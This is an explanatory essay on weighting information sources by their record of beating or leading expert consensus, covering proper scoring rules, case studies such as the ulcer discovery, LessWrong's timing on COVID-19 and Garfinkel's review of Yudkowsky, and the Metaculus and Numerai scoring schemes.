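# Weighting Information Sources by Their Record of Being Ahead of Consensus

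## What the method is and where the idea came from

Weighting sources by their record of being ahead of consensus means tracking when each source disagreed with the consensus, noting whether it turned out to be right or wrong, and using the whole record to decide how much its next claim should count. A source is anything whose claims someone can record and weigh, such as a person, a publication, a trader or an AI model. The consensus on a question is the view, or the probability, that most informed sources hold at a stated time. A source's weight is its share of influence on a combined judgement.

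The cause of stomach ulcers is a good example. For most of the twentieth century, doctors blamed gastric acid, under the dictum "no acid — no ulcer" (Van Der Weyden, Armstrong and Gregory, 2005, *The 2005 Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine*). Barry Marshall, a trainee physician at Royal Perth Hospital, and Robin Warren, a pathologist there, suspected a spiral bacterium that Warren had seen in biopsies. Their study of 100 patients, complete by May 1982, found the bacterium in every patient with a duodenal ulcer and in 80% of those with a gastric ulcer. The Gastroenterological Society of Australia rejected their abstract for its annual conference. The editor of *The Lancet* had trouble finding reviewers who agreed that the full paper was important, and published it only in June 1984. Marshall also drank a culture of the bacterium, and a biopsy ten days later showed severe gastritis. In February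 1994, a panel of the US National Institutes of Health concluded that ulcer patients with the infection should get antimicrobial drugs, according to The Biomedical Scientist. Marshall and Warren won the Nobel Prize in 2005.

Suppose Marshall had then made a claim about some other disease, and most specialists had rejected it. A reader who can't judge the evidence should give his claim some extra weight because he was right about ulcers. But that is one case, on a subject where he had his own data, and people tell the story because it came out well.

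Michael Burry's record raises the same question and offers more evidence. Burry made $700 million betting against the US housing market before the 2008 crash, according to Entrepreneur's *‘The Big Short’ Investor Michael Burry Bet $10 Million That AI Stocks*. The Irish Times' *AI bubble?* (2025) lists some of his later warnings. In 2019 he predicted a crash in passive investing. In 2021 he warned of the greatest speculative bubble of all time. In 2022 he suggested that the S&P 500, the main US share index, could fall below 1,900; it bottomed out at about 3,500 and stood near 7,000 in late 2025. In early 2023 he posted the single word "Sell".

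Then, in late 2025, Burry disclosed bets that pay off if the chipmaker Nvidia falls from about $190 to $110 and the software company Palantir from about $200 to $50 by 2027. TheStreet Pro's *The End Is Nigh?* reported during 2026 that Palantir had lost over 30% and Nvidia about 5%, so both had moved in the direction he predicted but were still far from the prices he named. *Michael Burry Is Almost All Long, but He Wants You to Read* (Ehsan, 2026) reported that at the end of November 2026 he held mostly stocks and was still pointing his followers to a warning about AI debt. Someone who knows only about 2008 would give that warning more weight than someone who knows his whole record, though even the full record doesn't show how much weight it deserves.

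### Yudkowsky's poll

In *The Correct Contrarian Cluster* (2009), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and artificial intelligence, proposed a way to find trustworthy dissenters. He guesses, though he admits he has no experiment to cite, that people who hold one contrarian view (a view that differs substantially from the consensus of its time) are more likely than average to hold others. For example, someone who thinks explosives brought down the World Trade Center is probably more open to homeopathy. Among these people, he expects to find a smaller group who disagree with experts for good reasons. Someone in this group might accept the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which every possible outcome of a measurement happens in its own branch of the world, after working through the arguments, while other contrarians accept it because they like the idea of strange things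 happening in other branches.

To pick out good dissenters, Yudkowsky would poll ten thousand members of the intelligentsia on a long list of contrarian views, including some he is unsure about. A few of the questions are anchors, whose answers the pollster already knows. His anchors were atheism (yes), many-worlds (yes) and philosophical zombies (no). Philosophical zombies are imaginary creatures physically identical to people but without consciousness. He left out natural selection and the World Trade Center theory, which he also regards as settled, because they are probably the wrong kind of controversy for this purpose. The pollster then looks at what people who got the anchors right believe about everything else. If they were much more likely than other contrarians to believe in cold fusion, Yudkowsky would take that as a reason to look harder at it. He also suggests a smaller version,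 in which the pollster calls a thousand economists, asks whether they have a strong opinion on many-worlds, and checks whether those who accept it forecast the economy differently from the rest.

He had never heard of anyone running such a survey. He also noted that all three anchors depend on abstract, logical argument, so people who get them right may not be especially good at, say, nutrition. Adding anchors from messier fields would help, but it would also make it more likely that one of the anchors is wrong.

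A reader of the essay raised a worse problem, asking how many-worlds could be a safe anchor for a layman if many people who understand the mathematics reject it. The reply was that anchors have to be true but needn't be easy. That's correct, but someone still has to know they are true. If experts still dispute an anchor, the poll selects people who agree with the pollster, and they are only as reliable as the pollster.

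### Counting only the disagreements

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and essayist, restated the idea in 2015 as a question about a "general factor of correctness". Psychologists infer general intelligence from the fact that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Alexander asked whether people who get one controversial question right also get others right more often than chance. His half-joking example was to find economists who had believed in pre-Clovis settlement of the Americas while it was unpopular, and follow their investment advice. Archaeologists long thought that the first people in the Americas belonged to the Clovis culture, and earlier settlement was a fringe idea before it became accepted.

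Alexander's main contribution was to propose scoring only a source's deviations from expert consensus. A source would gain a point for each deviation that proves right and lose one for each that proves wrong, and sources that never disagree would be excluded. If every right answer earned a point, the best strategy would be to agree with the experts about everything. Sources could then reach the top of the table by agreeing that, for example, black holes exist, and nobody would learn anything from their success.

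Suppose the consensus is right on 90 of 100 yes-or-no questions. A source that copies the consensus gets 90. A good dissenter departs from it on ten questions, is right on six of them, and gets 92. A bad dissenter also departs on ten, is right on two, and gets 84. All three totals look respectable because nearly all the points come from agreeing with experts. Alexander's count gives the good dissenter plus two, the bad one minus six, and the copier no score. This correction matters even more when sources answer different questions, since anyone can reach 99% by sticking to easy ones.

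Alexander was unsure what such a score would measure. It might only reflect intelligence or education. Or it might only identify the least reliable people. Those who believe in Bigfoot and astrology are probably wrong about many other things, which would produce a correlation without showing which careful dissenters to trust. His best evidence that the score could measure something more interesting was the superforecasters, who had the best results across many resolved questions in a forecasting tournament, though he noted that their success was in world affairs and might not carry over to other subjects.

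### Grading a probability

Scoring with plus and minus points treats every claim as a yes or no. Many useful claims come with a probability, and those can be judged in two ways.

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated source gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen. Calibration isn't enough to make a source useful. Where it rains on three days in ten, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone tell which days are more likely to be wet.

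The other is how close each forecast came to what happened. The Brier score squares the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A lower score is better. If the consensus gives an event a 20% chance, a source gives it 60%, and it happens, the source scores (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16 and the consensus scores (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64.

The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the source gave to what happened, and a score closer to zero is better. In the same case, the source scores ln 0.6 = −0.51 and the consensus scores ln 0.2 = −1.61.

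The Brier and logarithmic rules penalize confident mistakes differently. A source that gives 99% to an event that doesn't happen gets a Brier score of 0.98, close to the worst possible score of 1. Its logarithmic score is −4.61. If it had said 100%, its logarithmic score would be minus infinity, and so would its average, however good its other forecasts were. This difference matters for judging contrarians, who are often very confident.

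Both are proper scoring rules, meaning that a source gets its best expected score by reporting what it believes. Many natural-looking formulas lack this property. Suppose a source believes that an event has a 70% chance, and its penalty is the gap between forecast and outcome. If it reports 70%, its expected penalty is 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42. If it reports 100%, its expected penalty drops to 0.30, so the source does better by exaggerating. Under the Brier rule, the expected penalty is 0.21 for reporting 70% and 0.30 for reporting 100%.

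### Beating the consensus and leading it

"Ahead of consensus" can mean two things. A source beats the consensus when its claim is closer to the verified outcome than the consensus was at the time. It leads the consensus when it holds a view before the consensus adopts it, whether or not the view is true. Marshall and Warren did both, and their *Lancet* paper appeared about ten years before the panel's conclusion.

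Company earnings forecasts show the difference between leading the consensus and being more accurate than it. Suppose analysts on average expect a firm to earn $1.00 a share. Ann forecasts $1.20, and over the next month the other analysts move up to join her. Ben forecasts $0.96, and nobody follows him. The firm reports $0.95. Ann led the consensus but missed by 25 cents, while the original average missed by 5. Ben was more accurate than both, missing by 1 cent.

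In *Following the leader*, Cooper, Day and Lewis (2001) ranked analysts by how early their forecasts came and, separately, by how accurate they were. Analysts who led on timing moved share prices more than their followers did, and the timing rankings were more informative than the accuracy rankings. This gives traders who want to know where opinion is going a reason to watch the leaders. It is weaker evidence that the leaders are right, since prices can move simply because people listen to an analyst. Analysts' revisions also tracked recent share prices, so some of what they appeared to know first may already have been public.

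Alexander's own example now shows how doubt can arise, long after the event, about whether a source that led consensus also beat it. Monte Verde in Chile did more than any other site to establish pre-Clovis settlement. Testing announced in 1997 put people there about 14,500 years ago, more than 1,500 years before the Clovis sites. In March 2026, Surovell, Méndez and colleagues published *A mid-Holocene age for Monte Verde challenges the timeline of human colonization*, which they call the first independent investigation of the site in nearly 50 years. They report an 11,000-year-old layer of volcanic ash beneath the archaeological evidence of occupation, and argue that the site is at most 8,200 years old.

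That August, Dunham (2026), in *Researchers defend older age of key archaeological site in Chile*, reported the response of Tom Dillehay, who has studied Monte Verde since the 1970s. He said no investigator working there had ever seen such a layer. Surovell stands by the result. If the new date holds, Dillehay led the consensus on Monte Verde for almost three decades but was wrong about the site's age. The broader claim that people reached the Americas before Clovis could still be right. The archaeologist David Meltzer told Live Science that other sites also pre-date Clovis, though Surovell is less sure. Alexander's imaginary economists would likewise keep or lose their credit depending on whether someone had recorded their specific claim or their broader one.

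### The case for following the consensus

The simplest policy is to ignore all this and believe what most experts believe. *Losing Faith In Contrarianism* argues for this from the experience of a blogger who used to take dissenters seriously. The blogger would once have bet two to one that COVID-19 came from a laboratory, and gave real credence to the economist Robin Hanson's argument that medicine does little for health. After reading the long exchanges on each, the blogger found the laboratory theory far less plausible than an animal origin and would bet nine to one against Hanson. The blogger's explanation is that provocative claims spread because they are fun to read, while hardly anyone reads a dull literature review that confirms what people already thought.

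The essay doesn't count how contrarian claims fared, and readers disputed several of its examples, including whether the critics had understood Hanson. One reader also pointed to a bias in the sample. Contrarians who are right and articulate win people over, and then their view no longer looks contrarian, as happened with distrust of small psychology studies. Looking at today's contrarian claims will therefore miss many of the successes.

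Still, suppose that one contrarian claim in twenty is true (again an invented figure). A source whose contrarian claims came true four times as often would be extraordinary, yet the consensus would still be right in four out of five of its disputes with that source. Such a record justifies raising the probability of one of the source's contrarian claims from 5% to 20%, which can be enough to matter if the stakes are high or checking is easy.

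Scott Sumner, an economist writing for Econlib in 2022, frames the problem as choosing what fraction, *f*, of the weight to give your own view, with the remaining 1 − *f* going to the consensus. With *f* at 0.2, a personal view of 90% and a consensus of 10% combine to 26%. One reason to keep *f* low is the winner's curse. When ten oil companies bid for the same seabed, the winner is the one with the highest estimate, which is probably too high, so a sensible company lowers its bid. A reader who picks the boldest dissenter from a large field runs a similar risk of choosing an estimate that is too extreme.

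Sumner adds that people should understand why experts hold a view before they reject it. An outsider who finds an argument against evolution persuasive, and can't think of a reply, should still reject the argument, because nearly all scientists do and the outsider doesn't yet know why. Sumner allows himself to dissent on bank deposit insurance because he thinks he understands what other economists see in it. It seems fair to expect any source to be able to explain why the experts disagree with it.

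When everyone defers to others, their combined forecast can get worse. *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds* describes a study of Estimize, a website where users forecast company earnings. The more public information users viewed on the site before forecasting, the less they relied on their private knowledge. Their own forecasts became more accurate, but the combined forecast became less accurate because it included less of that knowledge. Experiments that hid information from randomly chosen users confirmed the effect, and Estimize switched to blind forecasting.

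Yudkowsky accepts that most of what the majority believes is true. He thinks dissenters are worth finding anyway because some of the majority's errors matter a great deal, and he gives diet as an example. Even so, he relies mostly on the arguments themselves and wants indirect evidence about the arguer to be "spice, not meat". A track record is most useful to people who can't follow the arguments or don't have time to.

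### The steps

1. Record what the source claimed, when, and how confidently.
2. Establish what the consensus was on that date.
3. When the answer is known, score both with the same proper scoring rule and take the difference. Some questions never get an answer and need another method.
4. Check whether luck could account for the difference.
5. Set a weight for the source's next claim, and revise it as results come in.
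6. Watch for sources that play to the scoring, and for weights that shut newcomers out.

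## Establishing what a source said and what the consensus was

Disagreements about whether a source was ahead of the consensus are often about what the source said or what everyone else thought at the time, rather than how things turned out. Whoever compiles the record can unintentionally bias its account of both, so it helps to make as many choices as possible in advance.

The compiler first chooses a body of text by a rule unrelated to whether the claims proved right, such as every column from 2020 to 2025 or every forecast in one book, and lists every checkable claim in it. Lists assembled from memory or from the source's own website contain too many hits, while critics' lists contain too many misses. If there is too much text, a random sample will do.

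Each claim then needs the date when other people could first read it and a question that a stranger could answer. Michael Burry's post "Sell", for example, gives no price or deadline, so any question made from it, such as "Will the S&P 500 be lower in twelve months?", is partly the compiler's invention. The compiler should write down what they added, and perhaps try two or three versions of the question to see whether the verdict changes.

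The compiler then establishes what the consensus was on the same date and, ideally, on the same question. The evidence could be a market price, a poll, a survey of experts, or statements from institutions that the compiler named beforehand.

The last things to set are the rules for judging the outcome, including how to treat near misses. *2025 in AI predictions*, a collection of graded public forecasts, includes a forecast that a model as good as OpenAI's o3 could fit into 256 gigabytes of memory by the third quarter of 2025. One model from the Chinese company DeepSeek came out in time but scored below o3. Its successor scored about the same as o3 but came out in the fourth quarter, so the forecast was graded "False, but close". A rule allowing one extra quarter would have made it a hit. A grader who decides whether to allow extra time after seeing the outcome will be tempted to allow it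 for sources they like.

### Was LessWrong early on COVID-19?

LessWrong is a forum that grew up around Eliezer Yudkowsky's essays on rationality. People sympathetic to it often say that its community saw the COVID-19 pandemic coming before others did, and some cite this as a reason to trust it on other subjects, including AI. The forum's posts carry dates, so anyone can check what its members wrote about the pandemic and when.

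In January 2020, shops in New York and several other North American cities sold out of face masks. The oldest LessWrong post tagged "covid-19" came well after that began. Its author, a self-described prepper, wrote cautiously and recommended vitamins. In a Morning Consult poll of January 24–26, 37% of Americans were very concerned about the virus spreading in the United States. In an Ipsos poll a few days later, 49% of Canadians thought it threatened the world, though only 16% thought it threatened them or their families. On February 2, the *New York Times* reported that many leading infectious disease experts now thought a pandemic likely. The second tagged LessWrong post appeared on February 5, and the posts didn't become really worried until the middle or end of the month. By then a few days made a difference:

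- **February 14–25:** The S&P 500 fell about 7.5%.
- **February 25:** San Francisco declared a state of emergency. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) warned that disruption to everyday life might be severe.
- **February 26:** Canada's health minister advised people to stockpile food and medication.
- **February 27:** A blogger published a call to prepare.
- **February 28:** The same text appeared on LessWrong, where it became the most prominent warning of the month.

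Going by these dates, the forum was three days behind the CDC and almost four weeks behind the experts in the *New York Times*. A note in the blogger's text suggests that some of it dates from February 26, still a day after the CDC's warning. Yet the post implied that nobody else was telling people to prepare.

Defenders of the community point to Dominic Cummings, then the British prime minister's chief adviser, who credited it with convincing him that Britain had to change its policy. His account shows that the danger wasn't obvious to everyone, but it is mainly evidence about what he read. Preppers on other forums may have said the same things earlier without anyone in Downing Street reading them. The British government didn't advise people to avoid non-essential contact until March 16, and it announced a lockdown on March 23. Both the bloggers and the 229 scientists who had called for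 tougher measures in an open letter by March 14 were ahead of that.

Members of the community also recommended masks when the US government didn't. That is a better example, although officials may have played masks down to protect supplies and, unlike bloggers, had to worry about causing panic. Some members reportedly foresaw a lockdown and chose whom to spend it with, but they may never have posted about it, and a compiler can't date a private conversation. Others cite microCOVID, a useful risk calculator from the community, but its public version came out in August 2020, after several similar calculators.

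The answer therefore depends on the comparison group. In an April 2020 interview, the biosecurity researcher Gregory Lewis said that many people in effective altruism, a movement that overlaps with LessWrong, had been comfortably ahead of most non-experts. But he said the British government's scientific advisers had been weeks ahead of the movement's discussions. Someone deciding whether to trust LessWrong over epidemiologists needs the comparison with experts. Testing whether the forum's teaching makes people better forecasters requires comparing its readers with similar people who never read it, such as computer science students at Berkeley.

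It also depends on whether the source is the forum or a person. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote about people in *On “armchair epidemiology”* (2020). He had told a friend on February 4 that ordinary flu was a much greater risk for the time being. On March 30 he wrote that he should have listened to individuals including Bill Gates, Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky, and not to the CDC or reassuring press articles. One reader, David Karger, asked how many people with similar reputations had turned out to be wrong. Aaronson agreed that contrarians who were wrong should get no extra credit, but he didn't count them. He advised taking the usual adjustment for seeing someone proved right and multiplying it by a thousand or so. Another reader said that plenty of experts had warned of the danger in January, and that their reports had led him to start preparing. Aaronson accepted that many medical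 experts had been early, and criticized the institutions instead.

Aaronson's February 4 email came two days after the *New York Times* report, so even a well-informed academic could be behind what specialists were telling reporters. Anyone who takes the consensus from people like Aaronson will find many more sources ahead of it than someone who takes it from specialists.

A forum with thousands of members will nearly always contain someone who raised the alarm early. If the whole forum gets credit for that person's warning, any large group will look prescient on almost any topic. A fairer rule, set in advance, might be to score each week's most upvoted post. Judging by its archive, LessWrong as a whole wasn't ahead of informed opinion on COVID-19. Some of its members may have been, but a list of names drawn up in late March isn't enough to establish that.

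### Garfinkel's review of Yudkowsky

An individual's record is easier to define, but someone still has to choose which claims to include. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (Garfinkel, 2022) collects forecasts by Yudkowsky that Garfinkel considered dramatic and overconfident. Yudkowsky had recently written as if AI were virtually certain to kill everyone, and Garfinkel worried that newcomers were accepting this on Yudkowsky's authority. He argued that they should defer to Yudkowsky no more than to any other smart person who has spent a long time on the subject.

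Garfinkel thought two of his six examples were fairly clear. In 1999, when he was about 20, Yudkowsky guessed that transformative nanotechnology would arrive by 2010 and expected it to cause human extinction by default. In 2001, he expected his small team to build an AI that would surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010.

Three more examples were open to dispute. In a 2008 debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky pictured a small team in a basement writing a program that would improve itself and suddenly become far more capable, without much computing power. Progress since then has relied on enormous amounts of computing power and data, which fits Hanson's side better. Garfinkel also thought Yudkowsky had treated his early arguments for AI risk as close to decisive when they had important gaps, and had relied too much on "coherence arguments", which try to predict how advanced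 AI will behave from a theorem about consistent choices. The sixth example was that Yudkowsky hadn't publicly acknowledged any of this.

Garfinkel called his own examples cherry-picked and said a fuller survey would make Yudkowsky look better. He thought the selection was fair because Yudkowsky already had many admirers and often drew attention to his own successes. Several commenters disagreed. Yudkowsky had disowned everything he wrote in 2001 or earlier, and the 2001 forecast included the words "only a guess" and depended on funding. One commenter complained that the post gave only negative examples, though its title implied a balanced discussion. A partial defense of using old forecasts is that most recent ones don't have clear outcomes yet.

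Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, objected to the whole method. He argued that people who develop new ideas will make mistakes, and that those with clean records mostly have them because they never made big claims. He thought Yudkowsky's record was a reason to take his ideas more seriously, even if his probabilities needed adjusting for overconfidence. Garfinkel replied that an innovative thinker can still give unreliable probabilities, and that it matters whether the risk is 5% or 99%.

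Garfinkel later said he should have explained how he found the examples. He had read old papers and mailing lists, and used the cases that came to mind first. He also conceded that he hadn't properly defended his conclusion about deference, and said he might drop the coherence example. He stood by his claim that there was a pattern of dramatic, overconfident predictions.

His examples are decent evidence that Yudkowsky has sometimes been badly overconfident. They are weak evidence of how often, because six bad forecasts out of eight would produce the same list as six out of eighty. His conclusion also compares Yudkowsky with other people, whose old forecasts he didn't search in the same way. In a footnote, he mentions that Hanson, in the same debate, praised Cyc, an AI project that now looks like a dead end. Scoring every forecast either man made in that debate would have been a fairer test.

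Records of the consensus are mostly missing too. Yudkowsky's 1999 essay reports that Eric Drexler, the best-known advocate of nanotechnology, was then guessing it would arrive around 2013. Yudkowsky's own guess was only a few years from Drexler's, but probably far from what most chemists expected.

### Vague claims, remembered hits and hindsight

Some claims are so loose that they can hardly fail. Dan Luu (2026), in *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*, checked the forecasts of Zitron, a widely cited AI skeptic. A Reddit user had marked Zitron wrong for saying that OpenAI would collapse within 12 to 24 months. Luu read the original and found that Zitron had said OpenAI would either collapse or raise a lot more money, and it raised the money. Luu excluded this prediction because it was almost bound to be true. That seems right, since a source could otherwise inflate its average by making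 many such claims. Other claims were firm enough to grade, such as Zitron's claim that Google's forecast of 500 million users for its Gemini assistant was so unrealistic that its chief executive should be fired. Gemini reached 750 million users.

Graders have even more discretion over near misses. Fans of the futurist Ray Kurzweil say that 86% of his predictions came true, but Luu went through the same predictions and got 7%. The gap is so large that they almost certainly used different rules.

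Sources also remember their own predictions selectively, favoring the successful ones. The biologist Paul Ehrlich took credit for foreseeing AIDS because he had predicted that overcrowding and hunger would spread disease. According to the journalist Dan Gardner, he rarely mentioned the mass starvation he had also predicted. One precaution is to choose sources for a reason other than their successful predictions. For *The track record of futurists seems fine*, Holden Karnofsky (2022) asked the consultancy Arb Research to grade the predictions of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, who clearly weren't famous just for having been right.

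Hindsight also distorts how people remember the consensus. After the event, it's hard to remember how uncertain people were, and easy to mistake the most embarrassing views for the general one. Saving the poll, price or official statement at the time prevents this. If nobody did, the compiler can estimate the consensus as a range, say 20% to 50%, and compare the source with both ends. A source that beats only one end hasn't clearly beaten the consensus.

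Some outcomes are disputed, including the many-worlds anchor in Yudkowsky's poll and some of Garfinkel's examples. Garfinkel's claim that the early arguments for AI risk had large gaps depends on his own criticisms of them, and he tells readers who find those criticisms unfair to ignore the example. It makes sense to keep such claims on the list but leave them out of the score until the dispute is resolved.

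### Grading with language models

Arb took about eight person-weeks to study three authors, including five to collect the data. Jonny Spicer's *Automating Arb's Big Three Report* tested whether language models could do this work, using a newspaper article by Asimov in which Arb had found 14 predictions. OpenAI's o1 found 10 of them. It left out two about fertility, perhaps because Spicer had asked only for predictions about technology, and probably merged two about space with others. It gave 7 of the 10 the same grade as Arb on a three-point scale.

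Repeat runs gave different lists. An older model, GPT-4o, found between 6 and 17 predictions in the same article, even with settings meant to make its answers repeatable. Spicer had also adjusted his instructions to bring the grades closer to Arb's, so agreement on a fresh text might be lower. But both models are now well out of date.

Newer models do well when the question is clear. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, had AI agents write 1,499 forecasting questions in autumn 2025 and look up the answers in January 2026. Three agents running on Google's Gemini 3 Pro judged each question, and Anthropic's Opus 4.5 judged the 131 on which they disagreed. An expert forecaster then checked 100 questions by hand and found four errors: two wrong answers and two questions the system should have annulled because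 the data wasn't available. Allowing for the small sample, the researchers estimated an error rate of 4.9%, with a plausible range from 1.6% to 9.8%. Checking by hand took 13 minutes a question, so checking a record of 1,000 claims would take more than 200 hours.

The error rate for a real person's claims is probably higher. Bosse and colleagues started with 14,073 draft questions and kept about 11%, after removing duplicates and keeping only those their agents rated highly for quality and clarity. Outside forecasters still called 12 of a sample of 149 ambiguous or otherwise flawed. Someone grading a pundit can't filter claims that heavily without creating a new selection problem.

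A few mistakes can also matter a lot when only disagreements count. If a source departs from the consensus 20 times, a 5% error rate means about one wrong grade, which moves the total by two points under Scott Alexander's plus-and-minus count. The mistakes may not be random. The Gemini agents tended to accept search snippets at face value, and a grader that does this could judge contrarian claims by what most websites say, which may be the consensus the source was disputing.

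People are already using models to grade real commentators. Luu asked ChatGPT for a list of Zitron's predictions, then read the posts it linked to. ChatGPT had misread some of them, usually in a way that made Zitron look wrong, so Luu dropped those predictions. He also had ChatGPT and Claude check his finished article. They caught several minor errors but missed one about which OpenAI model Zitron had meant, which a reader later spotted. Luu doesn't give an error rate. He is openly contemptuous of Zitron's work, and suggests that grading well would take a team of people working independently.

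In March 2026, a programmer named Dave Goldblatt went further and published machine-generated grades for 2,218 claims by Gary Marcus, another critic of the AI industry, without having a person check the grades. On frontpage, a mirror of the Hacker News forum, he said that his Claude and ChatGPT systems agreed on the main groups of claims but not on edge cases. He admitted that having a language model judge claims about language models was circular. Without a hand-checked sample, nobody can say how accurate the grades are.

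Several readers were impressed by how often Marcus was right. Others replied that many of his correct claims, such as that language models make mistakes, were ones almost everybody accepts. Alexander's count would leave such claims out.

Sage, the group Spicer works with, has discussed a public dashboard ranking many thinkers, and agreed in *Whose track record of AI predictions would you like to see* that cherry-picking whom to include would be bad. *Design Sketches* (2025), from the research organization Forethought, describes a more ambitious tool, a browser widget that would show how reliable a public figure has been on each topic. An AI system would collect the person's past statements, date a sample of them, and sort them into factual claims, predictions and promises. It would then check factual claims against primary sources, predictions against events, and promises against what the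 person did. Forethought estimates that this would cost between a few cents and a few hundred dollars per person.

For vague statements, Forethought suggests averaging the grades over the plausible readings, giving more weight to the more likely ones. That's better than letting the grader pick one reading. For controversial subjects, it suggests letting users name the sources they trust, or marking the claim as controversial. Marking the claim is safer, because letting users name their sources would bring back the problem with Yudkowsky's anchors.

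The design doesn't record what other people thought when a statement was made, so a commentator who only repeated safe opinions could earn an excellent rating. Forethought recognizes the danger of rewarding boring claims and proposes tracking who says interesting things. Storing the consensus with each statement when the system dates it would be simpler.

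## Scoring a source against the consensus

Once a compiler has a dated claim, the consensus on that date and an outcome, the most direct way to compare them is to subtract one logarithmic score from the other. Call the probability that the source gave to what happened *s*, and the probability that the consensus gave to it *c*. The relative logarithmic score is then:

ln *s* − ln *c* = ln(*s*/*c*)

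In the earlier case, a source gives an event 60% when the consensus gives it 20%. If the event happens, the source gains ln(0.6/0.2) = 1.10. If it doesn't, the source loses 0.69, because it gave that outcome 40% and the consensus gave it 80%. A source that copies the consensus always scores ln 1 = 0, which fits Scott Alexander's wish that agreement with the experts earn no credit. Small departures from the consensus count for little. At 25% against 20%, the source gains 0.22 or loses 0.06.

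An overconfident source can still score better than the consensus. If a source gives events a 60% chance and the consensus gives them 20%, the two score equally when about 39% of the events happen. If 45% happen, the source is overconfident, but it scores 0.11 higher per question on average because the consensus is further off. Richard Ngo defended Eliezer Yudkowsky by arguing that a thinker can need correcting for overconfidence and still be worth listening to, which could be true of a source like this.

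The score also depends heavily on the estimate of the consensus. If that estimate ranges from 20% to 50%, the same correct forecast of 60% scores 1.10 at the low end of the range and 0.18 at the high end.

Subtracting the consensus doesn't spoil the incentive to be honest. Suppose the source believes the event has probability *q* and reports *r*, while the consensus stands at *b*. Its expected relative score is:

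*q* ln *r* + (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *r*) − [*q* ln *b* + (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *b*)]

The part in square brackets doesn't contain *r*, so the source's report can't change it. The rest is the ordinary logarithmic score. Its slope is *q*/*r* − (1 − *q*)/(1 − *r*), which is zero when *r* = *q*, so the source does best by reporting what it believes. This argument fails if the source's report can move *b*.

### Metaculus's two benchmarks

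Metaculus, a forecasting website, has used two versions of this score. The older Relative score compares a forecaster with the median forecast. In late 2023, Metaculus began replacing it with the Peer score. To calculate a Peer score, Metaculus subtracts the average logarithmic score of everyone else on the question from the forecaster's own and multiplies the result by 100, according to its *Scores FAQ*.

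Metaculus (2022) illustrated the Relative score with three imaginary forecasters predicting whether the Tokyo Olympics would take place in 2021, which they did. The table gives their forecasts for the second day and Peer scores calculated from them.

| Forecaster | Forecast | Relative score | Peer score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 10% | −0.92 | −156 |
| B | 90% | 1.28 | +174 |
| C | 25% | 0.00 | −18 |

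Peer scores on a question always add up to zero, so the average participant gets zero. The average participant does worse than the median forecast, though, because combining forecasts cancels out some of their errors. Most forecasters therefore had negative Relative scores. Metaculus switched to Peer scores partly because it found that negative scores demoralized many forecasters, and partly so that it could improve its method of combining forecasts without changing everyone's scores.

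Those are good reasons for a website that wants people to keep forecasting, but the older score is better for finding sources that are ahead of the consensus. A positive Peer score only shows that someone beat the typical participant. Metaculus acknowledges that its combined forecast has a positive Peer score, so a forecaster could get one by copying it. If only Peer scores are available, the compiler can subtract the combined forecast's Peer score from the source's. With many participants, the result is close to a relative score.

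Even the Relative score can reward copiers if the prizes are badly designed. Metaculus used to divide its tournament prizes in proportion to *e* raised to the power of each forecaster's total score, multiplied by the share of the time they had an active forecast. A program that copied the median would score zero, but it would still earn a share of the prizes because *e*⁰ is 1. Most human forecasters scored below zero. Metaculus calculated that such a program would have come first in one real tournament and won about 15% of the prize money.

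Its answer was to hide the median for the first part of each question. A smarter program could guess 50% until the median was shown and then copy it, but in two past tournaments that program would have finished in the bottom half if the median had been hidden for 20–30% of each question. Someone scoring newspaper columnists can't hide the consensus from them, but can give no extra weight for a score of zero.

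### What a source adds

A source can be less accurate than the consensus and still improve it, if it adds information the other sources lack. The relative score doesn't measure this contribution. Numerai, a company that runs a hedge fund on stock predictions submitted by outside data scientists, has a score designed to measure it.

The data scientists stake Numerai's cryptocurrency on their models. Numerai combines the predictions into a Meta Model, in which models with larger stakes get more weight. Numerai's *Meta Model Contribution (MMC)* sets out how it then scores each model:

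1. Rank the model's predictions for all the stocks, and rescale the ranks to a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Do the same for the Meta Model.
2. Find the correlation between the two, ρ, and subtract ρ times the Meta Model from the model's predictions. The remainder has no correlation with the Meta Model.
3. For each stock, multiply the remainder by how far the outcome was above or below average. The average of these products is the model's contribution.

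The third step measures covariance, or how far two things vary together. The whole calculation comes to:

contribution = cov(model, outcome) − ρ × cov(Meta Model, outcome)

Suppose the Meta Model's covariance with the outcome is 0.030. One model has the same covariance with the outcome and a correlation of 0.9 with the Meta Model, so its contribution is 0.030 − 0.9 × 0.030 = 0.003. Another has a covariance of only 0.020 with the outcome, but its correlation with the Meta Model is 0.2, so its contribution is 0.020 − 0.2 × 0.030 = 0.014. The second model contributes nearly five times as much as the first, although its predictions were worse.

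A model that submits the Meta Model's predictions, or their exact reverse, contributes exactly zero, because the second step removes everything in both cases. The relative score would penalize a source that reliably predicts the opposite of a good consensus. Numerai's score gives that source zero, which also makes sense, because anyone could reverse its predictions to recover the consensus.

An earlier version removed each model from the combination in turn and measured how much worse the combination performed. Numerai's *MMC(2)*, which introduced the present method, explains that it uses covariance because correlation would ignore how far a model differs from the rest. With correlation, a model that made one tiny, lucky change to the Meta Model could look as valuable as one that added a lot of independent information. In its cryptocurrency tournament, Numerai now gives contribution ten times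 the weight of plain correlation when calculating a model's season score.

Some evidence from stock analysts suggests that distinct forecasts are worth more. *Classifying Forecasts* (Drake, Moon and Warren, 2024) sorted analysts' earnings forecast revisions into five types by how the analysts seemed to use public information. Adding an "independent" forecast, which gave little weight to public signals, was associated with four times as much improvement in the consensus as adding a "quant" forecast, which relied on company fundamentals. For a typical firm, adding a forecast of a type the consensus didn't yet include improved it 44% more than adding one of a type it already had.

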